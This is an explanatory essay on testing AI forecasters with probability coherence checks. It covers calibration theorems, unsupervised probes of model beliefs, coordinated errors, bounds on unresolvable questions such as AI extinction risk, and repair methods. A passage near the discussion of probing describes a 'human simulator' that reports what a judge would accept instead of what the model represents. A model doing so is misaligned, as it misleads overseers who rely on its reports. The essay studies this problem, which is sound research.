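| Outcome | True probability | After tripling | Stated probability |
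|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1875 |
| A only | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3750 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1250 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0000 |

The probability of A rises from 0.30 to 0.5625. The probability of B given A stays at one third, because tripling both A outcomes leaves their ratio unchanged, and the probability of B given not-A stays at two sevenths. Every violation is zero:

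| Check | The forecaster's answers |
|---|---|
| Negation | 0.5625 + 0.4375 = 1 |
| Sum rule | 0.5625 + 0.3125 = 0.1875 + 0.6875 |
| But | 0.6875 = 0.5625 + 0.1250 |
| Product rule | 0.5625 × 1/3 = 0.1875 |
| Total probability | 0.5625 × 1/3 + 0.4375 × 2/7 = 0.3125 |
| Bayes' rule | 0.5625 × (1/3) / 0.3125 = 0.60 |

The last answer, the probability of A given B, should be one third. On the question of A, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.279, compared with 0.21 for someone who states the true probability. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% has an expected score of 0.25, which is also better than this perfectly coherent forecaster's.

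Bayes' rule also prescribes tripling for some kinds of evidence. Suppose the forecaster reads a leaked memo that is three times as likely to exist if the first trial is going to succeed as if it is going to fail. The forecaster should then triple the weight of the A outcomes. If the memo is a forgery and the forecaster can't know that, the forecaster will reach these wrong numbers without any error in reasoning.

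A larger factor produces a larger error. Multiplying the A outcomes by 1,000 raises the probability of A to 99.8%, and every check still gives a violation of zero. Coherence limits which answers can go together, but it puts no limit on the answer to any single question unless the event is logically certain or impossible.

### Errors that depend only on the number

Some errors do break the laws of probability. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability *p* of every event but states another number, *f*(*p*), which depends only on *p* and not on what the question is about. Overconfidence can take this form. One example is a forecaster that doubles all its log-odds, which squares the odds:

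*f*(*p*) = *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

A forecaster that doubles the log-odds of the correct probability states 84% when it should state 70%, and 16% when it should state 30%. These two add up to 100%, as do its probabilities for any event and its negation, because doubling the log-odds treats both sides alike. But if each of three candidates has a one-third chance of winning, the correct odds for each are 1 to 2. Doubling the log-odds squares the odds to 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. The three stated probabilities then add up to 60%, so at least one of them must be wrong by 13 percentage points or more.

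No distortion of this kind can pass both negation and three-way partitions for all values of *p*. Suppose that *f* does pass. Take any *p* and *q* that add up to at most 1, and let *r* be the remainder, 1 − *p* − *q*. The partition check requires *f*(*p*) + *f*(*q*) + *f*(*r*) = 1, and negation requires *f*(*r*) + *f*(1 − *r*) = 1. Therefore

*f*(*p*) + *f*(*q*) = 1 − *f*(*r*) = *f*(1 − *r*) = *f*(*p* + *q*)

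Setting *p* and *q* to zero gives 2*f*(0) = *f*(0), so *f*(0) = 0, and negation then gives *f*(1) = 1. Since *n* copies of 1/*n* add up to 1, *n* × *f*(1/*n*) must also be 1, so *f*(1/*n*) = 1/*n*. Adding *m* of these gives *f*(*m*/*n*) = *m*/*n* for every fraction *m*/*n*.

For numbers that are not fractions, the proof uses the fact that a stated probability is never negative. This means that *f*(*p* + *q*) is never less than *f*(*p*), so *f* never decreases. A number such as 1/√2 has fractions as close as one likes on either side, and *f* leaves those fractions unchanged. Its value at 1/√2 lies between them, so it has to be 1/√2. The forecaster is therefore stating the true probability every time. (This is a case of a standard result that bounded additive functions are linear.)

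The proof needs both the negation check and the three-way partition check. A forecaster that answers one third to everything, or one that states *p*/2 + 1/6, passes every three-way partition but fails negation. The pull towards 50% in the sampling account of human judgment passes negation but fails partitions.

Coherence checks will detect a forecaster who exaggerates or hedges every answer by the same rule, if the tester includes partitions. But the proof doesn't require the undistorted probabilities to be true. They could come from any distribution Q, and passing would then show only that the forecaster reports Q faithfully.

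The checks also miss some kinds of overconfidence. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. One forecaster doubles the log-odds of each answer separately, so its probabilities for the three candidates add up to only about 71%, and the checks detect the error. Another squares the three probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100% before answering any questions. This forecaster is also overconfident, giving the leading candidate about 66%, but it passes every check because all its answers come from the same probability distribution.

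| | First candidate | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Doubling log-odds | 50% | 16% | 6% | 71% |
| Squaring weights | 66% | 24% | 11% | 100% |

The totals use unrounded figures. The two methods give the same result when there are only two candidates. With three, the second forecaster is overconfident about the favourite but still coherent, because it changed the whole distribution, while the first forecaster changed each answer separately.

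### Answering 50% to everything

Giving 50% to every question is the simplest distortion of all, with *f*(*p*) always equal to 0.5. It passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks: negation, paraphrase, implication, "and", "or", the sum rule and total probability. It fails the checks that multiply probabilities to get another one, or that add up mutually exclusive parts. (Total probability only averages them.)

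| Check failed | What the answers imply | What the forecaster says | Arbitrage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| But | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 | 0.170 |
| Product rule | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.069 |
| Chain of two conditions | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.185 |

These scores are far above the threshold of 0.01, so a tester who looks at the three checks will notice them. But an average can hide them, because the forecaster scores zero on the other seven checks, which brings its average arbitrage score down to about 0.04. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 0.06 in Paleka and colleagues' tests, so on that measure it was less coherent than this forecaster, which had not read the questions.

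Paleka and colleagues recognise that a bad forecaster can pass a single check in this way, but they expect that passing many different checks would be hard without a consistent model of the world. Passing them requires consistent probabilities but no knowledge of the world. Suppose a forecaster works out which combinations of events are logically possible and gives each the same probability. For two unrelated events A and B, it gives 50% to each, 25% to both, 75% to at least one, 25% to B without A, and 50% to B given A. These answers satisfy every check, yet the forecaster still scores 0.25 on each original question, the same as if it had answered 50% to everything.

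### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Asking a coherent forecaster about its own reliability cannot show whether it is calibrated. In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid proved that such a forecaster is certain that it will be calibrated in the long run. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) explains the result with a forecaster that gives a probability of snow each day, then learns whether it snowed and updates by Bayes' rule.

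The main step is short. Let π be the forecaster's probability of snow on a given day, and define the discrepancy as the outcome (1 or 0) minus π. By the forecaster's own lights, the average discrepancy is

π(1 − π) + (1 − π)(0 − π) = 0

This is true every day, whatever happened before, so the forecaster regards the discrepancies on different days as uncorrelated. Each has a variance of at most 1/4, so their average over *n* days has a variance of at most 1/(4*n*). After 400 days, the forecaster expects its average discrepancy to be within a few percentage points of zero. The same reasoning applies to any selection of days that depends only on past weather and the day's forecast, such as the days on which it said 70%.

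A forecaster can be coherent and still be wrong. If a forecaster is certain that snow falls independently with an 80% chance each day, it must also be certain that snow will fall on 80% of days in the long run, even in a town where it snows on half of them. Asking a forecaster how many of its 70% forecasts will come true is therefore another coherence check. Any coherent forecaster will expect 70% of them to, so the tester learns nothing about its calibration from the answer.

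A forecaster has less reason to be confident in its own calibration when questions never resolve, because Dawid's theorem assumes that it learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, it should still expect 70% of its 70% forecasts to come true on average, but it need not be certain that the actual share will be close to 70%. For example, if ten events all depend on one hidden cause, either all of them or none of them might happen.

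David Oakes replied in 1985 that no forecasting system can be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. If it snows on exactly those days when the forecast is below 50%, the forecaster is badly calibrated both on those days, when it always snows, and on the rest, when it never does. Learning from experience doesn't help, because the weather depends on each new forecast. Mark Schervish showed in the same year that every system fails on uncountably many sequences. Dawid answered that a coherent forecaster gives all these sequences together a probability of zero.

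Belot's reply uses a different measure of size. He proves that the sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated form a "meagre" set, the topologist's term for a negligible one, so failure is typical. The proof can be described as a game in which two players take turns extending a record of snowy and snowless days, each adding as many days as they like. The first player tries to make the forecaster end up calibrated, but the second can always prevent this by adding days that contradict the forecasts. If the forecaster has been perfectly calibrated so far, a run of such days as long as the existing record pushes the average discrepancy to at least 0.25 for either the high or the low forecasts. The second player can do this again after every turn, so the discrepancies never settle at zero.

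"Typical" in this sense doesn't mean "likely". Forecasts don't affect the weather, and Belot accepts that his result poses no special problem for practical statisticians. Events that people can influence are less clear, since a warning that a dam will probably fail may lead someone to repair it. Belot is arguing against the view that rationality consists of having coherent probabilities and updating them by Bayes' rule. On that view, a rational forecaster must be certain of success even if it knows it would fail in most possible cases, in Belot's sense of "most". This seems a fair objection to treating the forecaster's certainty as evidence. Whether a coherent forecaster is calibrated depends on how well its starting distribution fits the world, which its own confidence can't establish.

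### Looking for beliefs inside a model

The same problem arises when researchers look for a model's beliefs in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model represents as true, even when its output is false. They had no labels showing which statements were true, so they searched the activations for a pattern that gave a statement and its negation opposite truth values.

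They turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and removed the average difference between "yes" texts and "no" texts. Then they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to give a probability *p*⁺ that the first text is true and *p*⁻ that the second is. Training minimised

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻]²

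The first term is the negation check. A probe that always answered 0.5 would pass it, so Burns and colleagues added the second term to reward confidence. Answering 0.5 to both a statement and its negation now gives a loss of 0.25, while answering 1 to one and 0 to the other gives a loss of zero.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards particular answers. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead a model called UnifiedQA by first showing it questions with wrong answers. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

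A probe that calls every truth false and every falsehood true also satisfies negation, so the loss can't distinguish it from an accurate probe. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the correct reading without labels. "A and B" can't be more likely than A, and swapping truth and falsehood would reverse that order.

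Other wrong answers are harder to exclude. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss by encoding any division of the questions into two groups. For example, the groups could be questions with an odd number of letters and questions with an even number. Let *h* be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the rest, and set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first term is then (*h* − *h*)² = 0, and the second is also zero because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always zero. In a second theorem, they proved that any probe can be turned into one for any other grouping, without changing a symmetric version of the loss, by subtracting both of its probabilities from 1 wherever it disagrees with the new grouping.

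The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probe was meant to detect whether each review was positive. Its accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting values, produced a probe that distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

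In a more realistic test, the prompt included a character's opinion ("Alice thinks it is positive"), and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In another, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. She had not yet given an opinion on the text in question, but nearly half the probes still predicted the wrong answer she would be expected to give. (Farquhar and colleagues caution that a probe in the film test might merely have noticed whether two words in the prompt matched.)

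Checking more laws of probability would rule out some of the probes that track something other than truth. If one event implies another, a probe that detects the word "Banana" will eventually label the first true and the second false. A probe that tracks Alice's opinions is harder to rule out, because a person's beliefs can obey all the laws at once. Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter methods to fail for this reason, since a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different people believe. Dies and colleagues, who tested activations for coherence between pairs of statements, point out that passing the test on every pair would not show that one distribution fits all the statements. Even a distribution that did fit them all might represent Alice's beliefs.

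Later researchers tried other ways to make truth stand out. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the problem that the most prominent feature left after removing the difference between "yes" and "no" may not be knowledge. The method groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, so that a feature such as Alice's opinion no longer dominates.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) adds a different requirement. Its method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. The second condition favours labels that follow some concept the model has already learned. The method used no correct labels, but training on the labels it found matched training on correct ones for common misconceptions and school mathematics.

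The method did no better than chance when the researchers preferred poems that mentioned the sun, because the model had no reason to connect that with quality. In another test, the task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Human labels never contradicted one another but were only 60% accurate, while the method reached 80%. The human labels satisfied the same consistency rule imposed on the method, so the difference must have come from what the model knew about men's and women's writing.

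Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several such methods on material where something other than truth was prominent. The task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, using a collection where correctness was unrelated to political stance. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Combining several predictors, or adding some training on easy questions with known answers, helped only partly. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 from 2024, so stronger models might do better, but the logical problem would remain, because many candidates are consistent and consistency alone can't identify the true one.

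### Is coordinated error hard to produce?

FutureSearch accepts that forecasts can be consistent and wrong, but thinks this takes effort, because each forecast has to be defensible by itself and "they must all be wrong together, in a coordinated direction". It argues that once an agent makes reasonable forecasts on individual questions, coherence is the main thing it still has to achieve.

Coherence is good evidence against errors that arise separately for each question. Suppose a forecaster's errors on an event and its negation are independent, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The total of the two probabilities will then typically miss 100% by about 14 points. It will equal 100% only if the errors cancel exactly, which is unlikely to happen by chance across many questions.

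Errors can easily cancel, though, if they have a common source. Suppose a shared error, with a standard deviation of 10 points, raises the answer for the event and lowers the answer for its negation by the same amount. Each answer also has an independent error of 2 points. The shared error cancels when the answers are added, so the check measures only the independent errors. The total typically misses 100% by only 2.8 points, although each answer is typically off by 10.2.

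Training data may produce errors that coherence tests miss, because all of a model's answers come from the same network, trained on the same text. Burns and colleagues note that a model that learns to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions. A misconception that appears throughout the text may affect every related answer. If news reports exaggerate how often ceasefires collapse, for example, a model trained on them could be too pessimistic about every ceasefire and everything that depends on one. Comparing it with another company's model would not help much if both had learned from the same reports.

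Text from the internet also contradicts itself, which lends some support to FutureSearch's position. Different wordings of a question may lead a model to draw on different sources, and its answers will then conflict. So shared training data produce coordinated errors mainly where the sources agree. Such agreement seems more likely for a widespread assumption about the distant future than for a disputed election next month.

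A false premise can make errors even more consistent with one another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a president will run again, when the true chance is 10% because she has privately decided to retire. Her party has a 60% chance of winning if she runs and a 40% chance if she doesn't. Whether or not she runs, the head of the central bank has an 80% chance of staying in the job if the party wins and a 20% chance if it loses. The forecaster gets these four conditional probabilities right.

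| Event | Forecast | True probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president runs | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Her party wins | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| The central banker stays | 54.8% | 45.2% | 9.6 points |

The forecaster makes one mistake and reasons correctly from it, so the resulting errors are consistent with each other without any effort. A less careful forecaster might reveal the problem by giving the party a 42% chance when asked about it separately.

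FutureSearch's reviewer would have trouble with this case. The Austrian forecasts looked absurd because of the conditional probability they implied. Here the conditional probabilities are correct and the other forecasts are plausible, so the reviewer would have to know about the president's decision to find the error. A reviewer trained on the same news reports would probably believe the same false premise.

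Measurements also suggest that shared error is common. When Chen and Li asked models the same question in two formats, around half to nearly nine tenths of the average error shifted both answers away from the truth in the same direction. More questions about each event might have exposed some of this shared error.

FutureSearch found a strong correlation between its consistency measure and accuracy. However, its questions resolved within weeks or months, and its agents could read dozens of recent pages about each one, so they had a good chance of finding evidence against a false premise. Forecasts for 2050 may all depend on a few assumptions about economic growth or technology that no current page can refute, so coordinated error is likely to be a bigger problem where accuracy can't be measured.

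A model might also predict what people believe instead of what is true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites a distinction that Paul Christiano and colleagues drew in 2021 between a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents about the world, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. If people reward answers that look right to them, both will get the same reward wherever people can't see the mistake. The paper proposes training a model under judges of varying quality and then asking it to answer as if an ideal judge were watching.

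Coherence checks can catch some human simulators, because people are often incoherent. A model that imitated typical answers to the Linda problem would fail the check on "and". Even imitating the average of several coherent people can cause a violation. Suppose one person gives A a 10% chance and B given A a 90% chance, while another gives 90% and 10%. To be coherent, both must give "A and B" a 9% chance. The averages are 50%, 50% and 9%, but the product rule requires 25% for "A and B". These averages have an arbitrage score of 0.048, nearly five times the threshold.

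A model that imitated one careful, coherent expert would pass every coherence test. If that expert was wrong about how fast a technology would spread, the model would repeat the error in every forecast that depended on it, and give the expert's consistent reasons for it.

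## Using questions that resolve to constrain those that do not

Many questions that never resolve are closely related to questions that do. For example, we will learn whether two countries signed a treaty, though we may never learn whether it prevented a war. A forecaster can build a record on signings, and coherence then limits the probabilities it can assign to the treaty's effects.

### The range that known probabilities allow

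George Boole described the aim of probability theory as finding the probability of one event from the known probabilities of others connected with it. Usually the known probabilities allow more than one answer. De Finetti proved that the possible answers form an interval, a result he called the Fundamental Theorem of Probability. *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates* (Mundici, 2021) gives a short geometric proof.

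The coherent probabilities for the new event form an interval with no gaps because distributions can be mixed. Suppose two distributions over the atoms fit the known probabilities, but one gives the new event 10% and the other gives it 25%. Any weighted average of the two also fits, and changing the weights can give the new event any probability from 10% to 25%. If the known probabilities are incoherent, no distribution fits them and the interval is empty.

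A linear program finds the two ends of the interval. Its unknowns are the probabilities of the atoms, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1. For each known event, the probabilities of the atoms in which it happens must add up to its known probability. Minimizing the new event's probability under these constraints gives the lower end of the interval, and maximizing it gives the upper end.

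Let C be "the treaty is signed by 2030", which will resolve, and U be "the signed treaty prevented a war", which never will. Take U to mean that the countries would have gone to war by the end of 2035 without the treaty, and did not because of it. There are three atoms: the countries sign and the treaty prevents a war (*x*₁), they sign and it doesn't (*x*₂), or they don't sign (*x*₃). If 0.3 is the right probability for C, the program is

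smallest and largest *x*₁, where *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 0.3 and *x*₃ = 0.7

If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a treaty will be signed (C), coherence requires only that the probability of it being signed and preventing a war (U) be between 0 and 30%. Since U requires C, the product rule gives P(U) = 0.3 × P(U given C). A forecaster that thinks the treaty would have a 10% chance of preventing a war must give U 3%, and one that thinks it would have a 90% chance must give U 27%. Both are coherent, and both could have an excellent record on signings, because P(U given C) cannot be checked against outcomes.

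The cap may also disappear when C resolves. If the countries don't sign, U is false. If they do sign, the two forecasters should move to 10% and 90%, and knowing that C happened doesn't help us choose between them.

### Which further questions help

Adding another resolvable question may or may not narrow the interval. The table uses made-up probabilities and keeps C at 30% throughout.

| Added question | Its probability | Possible range for U |
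|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% to 30% |
| Will they sign by 2030 and still go to war by the end of 2035? | 12% | 0% to 18% |
| Will the negotiators win the Nobel Peace Prize by 2032? | 5% | 0% to 30% |
| Will the countries go to war by the end of 2035, with or without a treaty? | 20% | 0% to 30% |

A war after the signing would show that the treaty had failed, so 12 of the 30 percentage points can't belong to U. A Nobel Prize is compatible with the treaty having prevented a war and with its having made no difference. Someone might regard the prize as good evidence for U, but that is a judgment about a conditional probability, which doesn't follow from logic alone. For the last question, any war by 2035 rules out U, but all of the 20% could fall in futures without a treaty, so the cap doesn't change. It would start to fall only if the probability of war exceeded 70%.

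In general, the answers to the resolvable questions divide the future into cases. Some of these cases guarantee U, some rule it out, and the rest leave it open. If the probability of every case is known, then

P(cases that guarantee U) ≤ P(U) ≤ 1 − P(cases that rule U out)

The width of the interval is the total probability of the open cases. A new question narrows it only by splitting an open case so that U is definitely true or definitely false in at least one of the parts. With the question about war after a signing, the only open case is a treaty followed by peace, which has a probability of 18%. The prize question would split this case into two smaller ones that are both still open, so the width would stay at 18%.

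Adding more such questions leaves the lower end of the treaty interval at zero. Peace after a treaty never guarantees that the treaty was responsible, because peace might have lasted anyway. Other distant questions do have a lower bound above zero. If the right probability of a treaty by 2030 is 30%, the probability of a treaty by 2060 must be at least 30%, because any treaty signed by 2030 is also signed by 2060.

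The upper end is also the lowest price at which a bettor can cover the payout on a ticket on U. The bettor buys a ticket on C for 30 cents and sells one on "treaty and war" for 12 cents. This package costs 18 cents and pays $1 if the countries sign and stay at peace, which they must do if U is true. If a forecaster gives U 25%, the bettor can sell the forecaster a ticket on U for 25 cents, buy the package and keep at least 7 cents, even if nobody ever finds out whether U is true.

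In *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, Lad, Dickey and Rahman extend the method to less exact inputs, such as bounds on a probability or a ranking of several probabilities. If one trusts only that C lies between 25% and 35%, the cap on U becomes 35%. A ranking can narrow the interval much more. Suppose someone judges that the treaty, if signed, is at least as likely to prevent a war as not. Then U must be at least 15%, half of C's 30%, and the question about war after a signing caps it at 18%. Because the lower bound comes entirely from a judgment that nobody can check, this range is less reliable than its narrowness suggests.

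### Choosing near-term questions for a distant one

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for finding near-term questions that bear on a distant one. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applies it to whether AI will cause human extinction, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from today's probability of the distant event and branches with each intermediate event to show how that probability would change.

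The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. They asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that person's estimate a lot. At first they fixed the dates at 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these didn't work well for people who expected rapid progress in AI, so the researchers began asking participants to propose their own. From the answers they wrote 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters rated these, spending about a minute on each, and then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list.

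For each question *c*, the superforecasters gave its probability and the probability of extinction if *c* happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction they should expect *c* to remove. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero for a forecast of 0% or 100% and highest at 50%:

H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

Share removed = 1 − [P(*c*) × H(P(U given *c*)) + P(not *c*) × H(P(U given not *c*))] / H(P(U))

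For the treaty, suppose P(U given C) is 50%, so P(U) is 15%. The uncertainty about U is then 0.423, and it would rise to 0.693 if the countries signed and fall to zero if they didn't. The probability-weighted average is 0.208, so learning about C should remove about 51% of the uncertainty. This measure uses the forecaster's conditional probabilities as they are, so the Nobel question can also score above zero even though it leaves the interval unchanged.

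McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those that resolve later, theirs were eleven times as informative, but this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). The interview questions did better, as expected, because the sites don't choose questions for their bearing on extinction.

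Each question removed only a small share of the uncertainty. The most informative one, whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world would respond ineffectively, removed 6.3% on average. The best question from the sites removed 0.28%.

Among the 2030 questions, the highest share was 3.6%, for whether AI systems would shut many people out of things like voting or their bank accounts. Most of this comes from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gives a share of 25%. The other seven superforecasters' shares must have averaged about 0.5%.

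The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk were also unstable. Two of the seven who answered surveys in both July 2023 and early 2024 raised theirs about fourfold, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers suggest that events between the surveys, or the exercise of thinking through scenarios, may explain these increases. In the original ratings, only two of 15 questions would have moved the group's average that much if they had resolved "yes".

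The survey included a coherence check. Extinction (U) must be at least as likely as extinction together with *c*, so P(U) must be at least P(*c*) × P(U given *c*). Someone who gives *c* a 20% chance, and extinction a 2% chance if *c* happens, must give extinction at least a 0.4% chance overall. The researchers asked participants to revise answers that broke this rule and report that participants often struggled with it at first.

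The floor is only as reliable as the conditional probability behind it, on which the experts and superforecasters differed sharply. The experts thought that learning whether an aligned AI of general ability would exist by 2070 would remove 14.7% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.4% for the superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their estimates as they said they would. That would show whether people can predict how they will change their minds, but not whether those changes make their estimates more accurate.

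### Coherence at two, five and ten years

This use of resolvable questions requires the forecaster to stay coherent as questions become more distant. Andrews and Sarkar provide some evidence on this from GPT-OSS-120B's long-range stock forecasts.

| Forecast for | Average arbitrage score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The next trading day | 0.0021 | 0.0015 to 0.0027 |
| One day in two years | 0.0080 | 0.0064 to 0.0099 |
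| One day in five years | 0.0070 | 0.0056 to 0.0088 |
| One day in ten years | 0.0077 | 0.0060 to 0.0096 |

The long-range scores are clearly higher than the next-day score, but the researchers changed the question as well as the date. In the long-range prompt, they defined the target as the first trading session after an anniversary and warned the model not to forecast the total return over the intervening years. They also told it to assign no probability to delisting.

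The model could produce violations just by ignoring the delisting instruction. If it held back 2% for delisting both when asked about a range of returns and when asked about all the other ranges, the two answers would add up to 98%. That is enough for an arbitrage score of 0.01, which is higher than any average in the table.

Smaller changes in wording also affected this model. Its next-day forecasts were significantly more coherent when the introduction asked it to consider the next three days instead of the next two. One could separate the effect of the date from that of the wording by asking about the next day in the long-range wording, with the same definitions and assumption about delisting.

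The three long-range prompts differ only in the number of years, so they can be compared, and coherence does not appear to worsen between two years and ten. This is only mildly reassuring, because the task hardly gets harder as the horizon lengthens. A model can answer all three prompts from how often past returns fell in each range, without predicting the state of the economy in ten years. It could not answer a question about a treaty or a new technology this way.

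### Thirty days and thirty years

FutureSearch measures consistency by how much a reviewing model has to revise an agent's forecasts. It claims that this measure applies to distant questions too: "nothing about it privileges 30-day questions over 30-year ones". This is true of the calculation, which needs no outcomes. But FutureSearch's evidence doesn't show that the measure is as informative about accuracy at 30 years, because it all comes from questions that resolved within weeks or months. FutureSearch itself would not trust any single number for forecasts over a decade-long horizon.

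The measure depends on two conditions that are testable only at short range. First, the agent's individual forecasts must already be reasonable, which Brier scores can confirm for questions about next month. Second, the reviewer must be able to recognise an implausible combination of forecasts. At 30 years, the reviewer's judgment of what is plausible is itself a long-range forecast that nobody has scored.

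One of the two treaty forecasters gives U a probability of 3% and the other gives it 27%, and each has a matching conditional probability. A reviewer with no opinion about treaties would leave both forecasts unchanged and rate them equally consistent. A reviewer that thought treaties rarely prevent wars would lower the 27%, and the difference between the forecasters' scores would measure how closely they agree with the reviewer.

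FutureSearch could test how far the claim extends by recording consistency scores now for questions that resolve in one, two and five years, then checking whether the rank correlation of 0.85 with accuracy holds as each group resolves. If the correlation had fallen by the second year, there would be little reason to rely on it at thirty years. If it held for five years, the case for using it on longer horizons would be much stronger, although applying it at thirty years would still be an extrapolation.

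## Making forecasts coherent, and what the checks then show

When a forecaster's answers conflict, one can adjust the numbers until they agree or train the forecaster to give more consistent answers. Both approaches improve results on coherence checks, but their effect on accuracy varies widely, and one method that removed every violation made the forecasts less accurate.

### Moving to the nearest coherent forecast

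Projection replaces an incoherent forecast with the nearest coherent one. This always lowers the summed squared error, but it can increase the error of a single answer. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. A win by at least five points is also a win by at least one, so it can't be more likely. Projection changes both answers to 45%.

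| True probabilities | Squared distance from the truth before | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.005 |
| 40% and 30% | 0 + 0.04 = 0.04 | 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025 |

If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the total improves even though projection makes a correct answer wrong. Lowering the 50% to 40% would have been better, with a total of 0.01. Raising the 40% to 50% would also have made the answers coherent, but the total would have risen to 0.05. We can't tell from the two answers alone which one to move.

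Something similar would have happened with GPT-5.1's forecasts in Yuan and colleagues' study. Its Brier score was 0.1517 on the original questions and 0.1765 on their negations. Projecting a pair moves each answer by half the discrepancy, which lowers the summed error by half the squared discrepancy, or 0.0234 on average. The two new answers add up to 100%, so they have the same error:

(0.1517 + 0.1765 − 0.0234) / 2 = 0.1524

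Projecting only the negation pairs would therefore have improved the forecasts on the negations considerably and made those on the original questions very slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues projected larger groups, which also contained partitions and chains of nested events. That lowered the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%, to 0.1474.

### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built a similar repair into a forecaster, using their logarithmic market instead of squared distance. To answer a question, their ArbitrageForecaster goes through four steps:

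1. It generates one or more related questions, such as the negation.
2. It puts the original question and the related ones to an ordinary forecaster, separately.
3. It calculates the prices that would give a trader the largest guaranteed profit against those answers. These prices are coherent.
4. It returns the new price for the original question and discards the rest.

If the ordinary forecaster gives 50% to a question and 60% to a paraphrase of it, ArbitrageForecaster returns about 55% for the question. But its own answers can be incoherent too. When someone asks it the paraphrase, it generates a further paraphrase for comparison, and the ordinary forecaster might give that one 70%. ArbitrageForecaster would then return about 65%, still ten points away from its answer to the original question.

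Running the procedure on its own output can reduce such gaps, but with a check on two questions, each extra round doubles the number of queries, so four rounds take 16. Paleka and colleagues tried up to four rounds with GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model. Repairing either negations or paraphrases made the forecaster more coherent on the kind repaired, and one version repaired both without either repair undoing the other. The gain was smallest for the law of total probability. But neither the forecaster's coherence on checks outside the repair nor its accuracy reliably improved.

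GPT-5.1's scores on negations suggest one possible reason. The guaranteed improvement applies to the whole group of questions, but ArbitrageForecaster keeps only the answer to the original question. If the ordinary forecaster answers the generated questions less accurately than the original question, the repair brings those errors into the original answer.

### Using the reasons behind the forecasts

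A person who noticed that two forecasts conflicted would want to know the reasons for each. The forecast of a narrow win might rest on how a party chose its candidate, and the forecast of a large win on the economy and the polls. Yuan and colleagues built a system that uses these reasons:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes related questions for each original question, making a cluster of about seven on average. The cluster contains the negation, a chain of nested events and, where possible, a partition.
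2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and answers each question separately, with a probability, a short explanation, arguments for and against, and the main uncertainties.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads the whole cluster with all the probabilities and reasoning, and gives a new probability for each question.

Yuan and colleagues trained the smaller model to minimise

0.33 × Brier score + 0.33 × violations + 0.34 × squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts

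The Brier score covers only the original questions, because the researchers had no recorded outcomes for most of the generated ones. The last term discourages the model from changing a forecast without a good reason.

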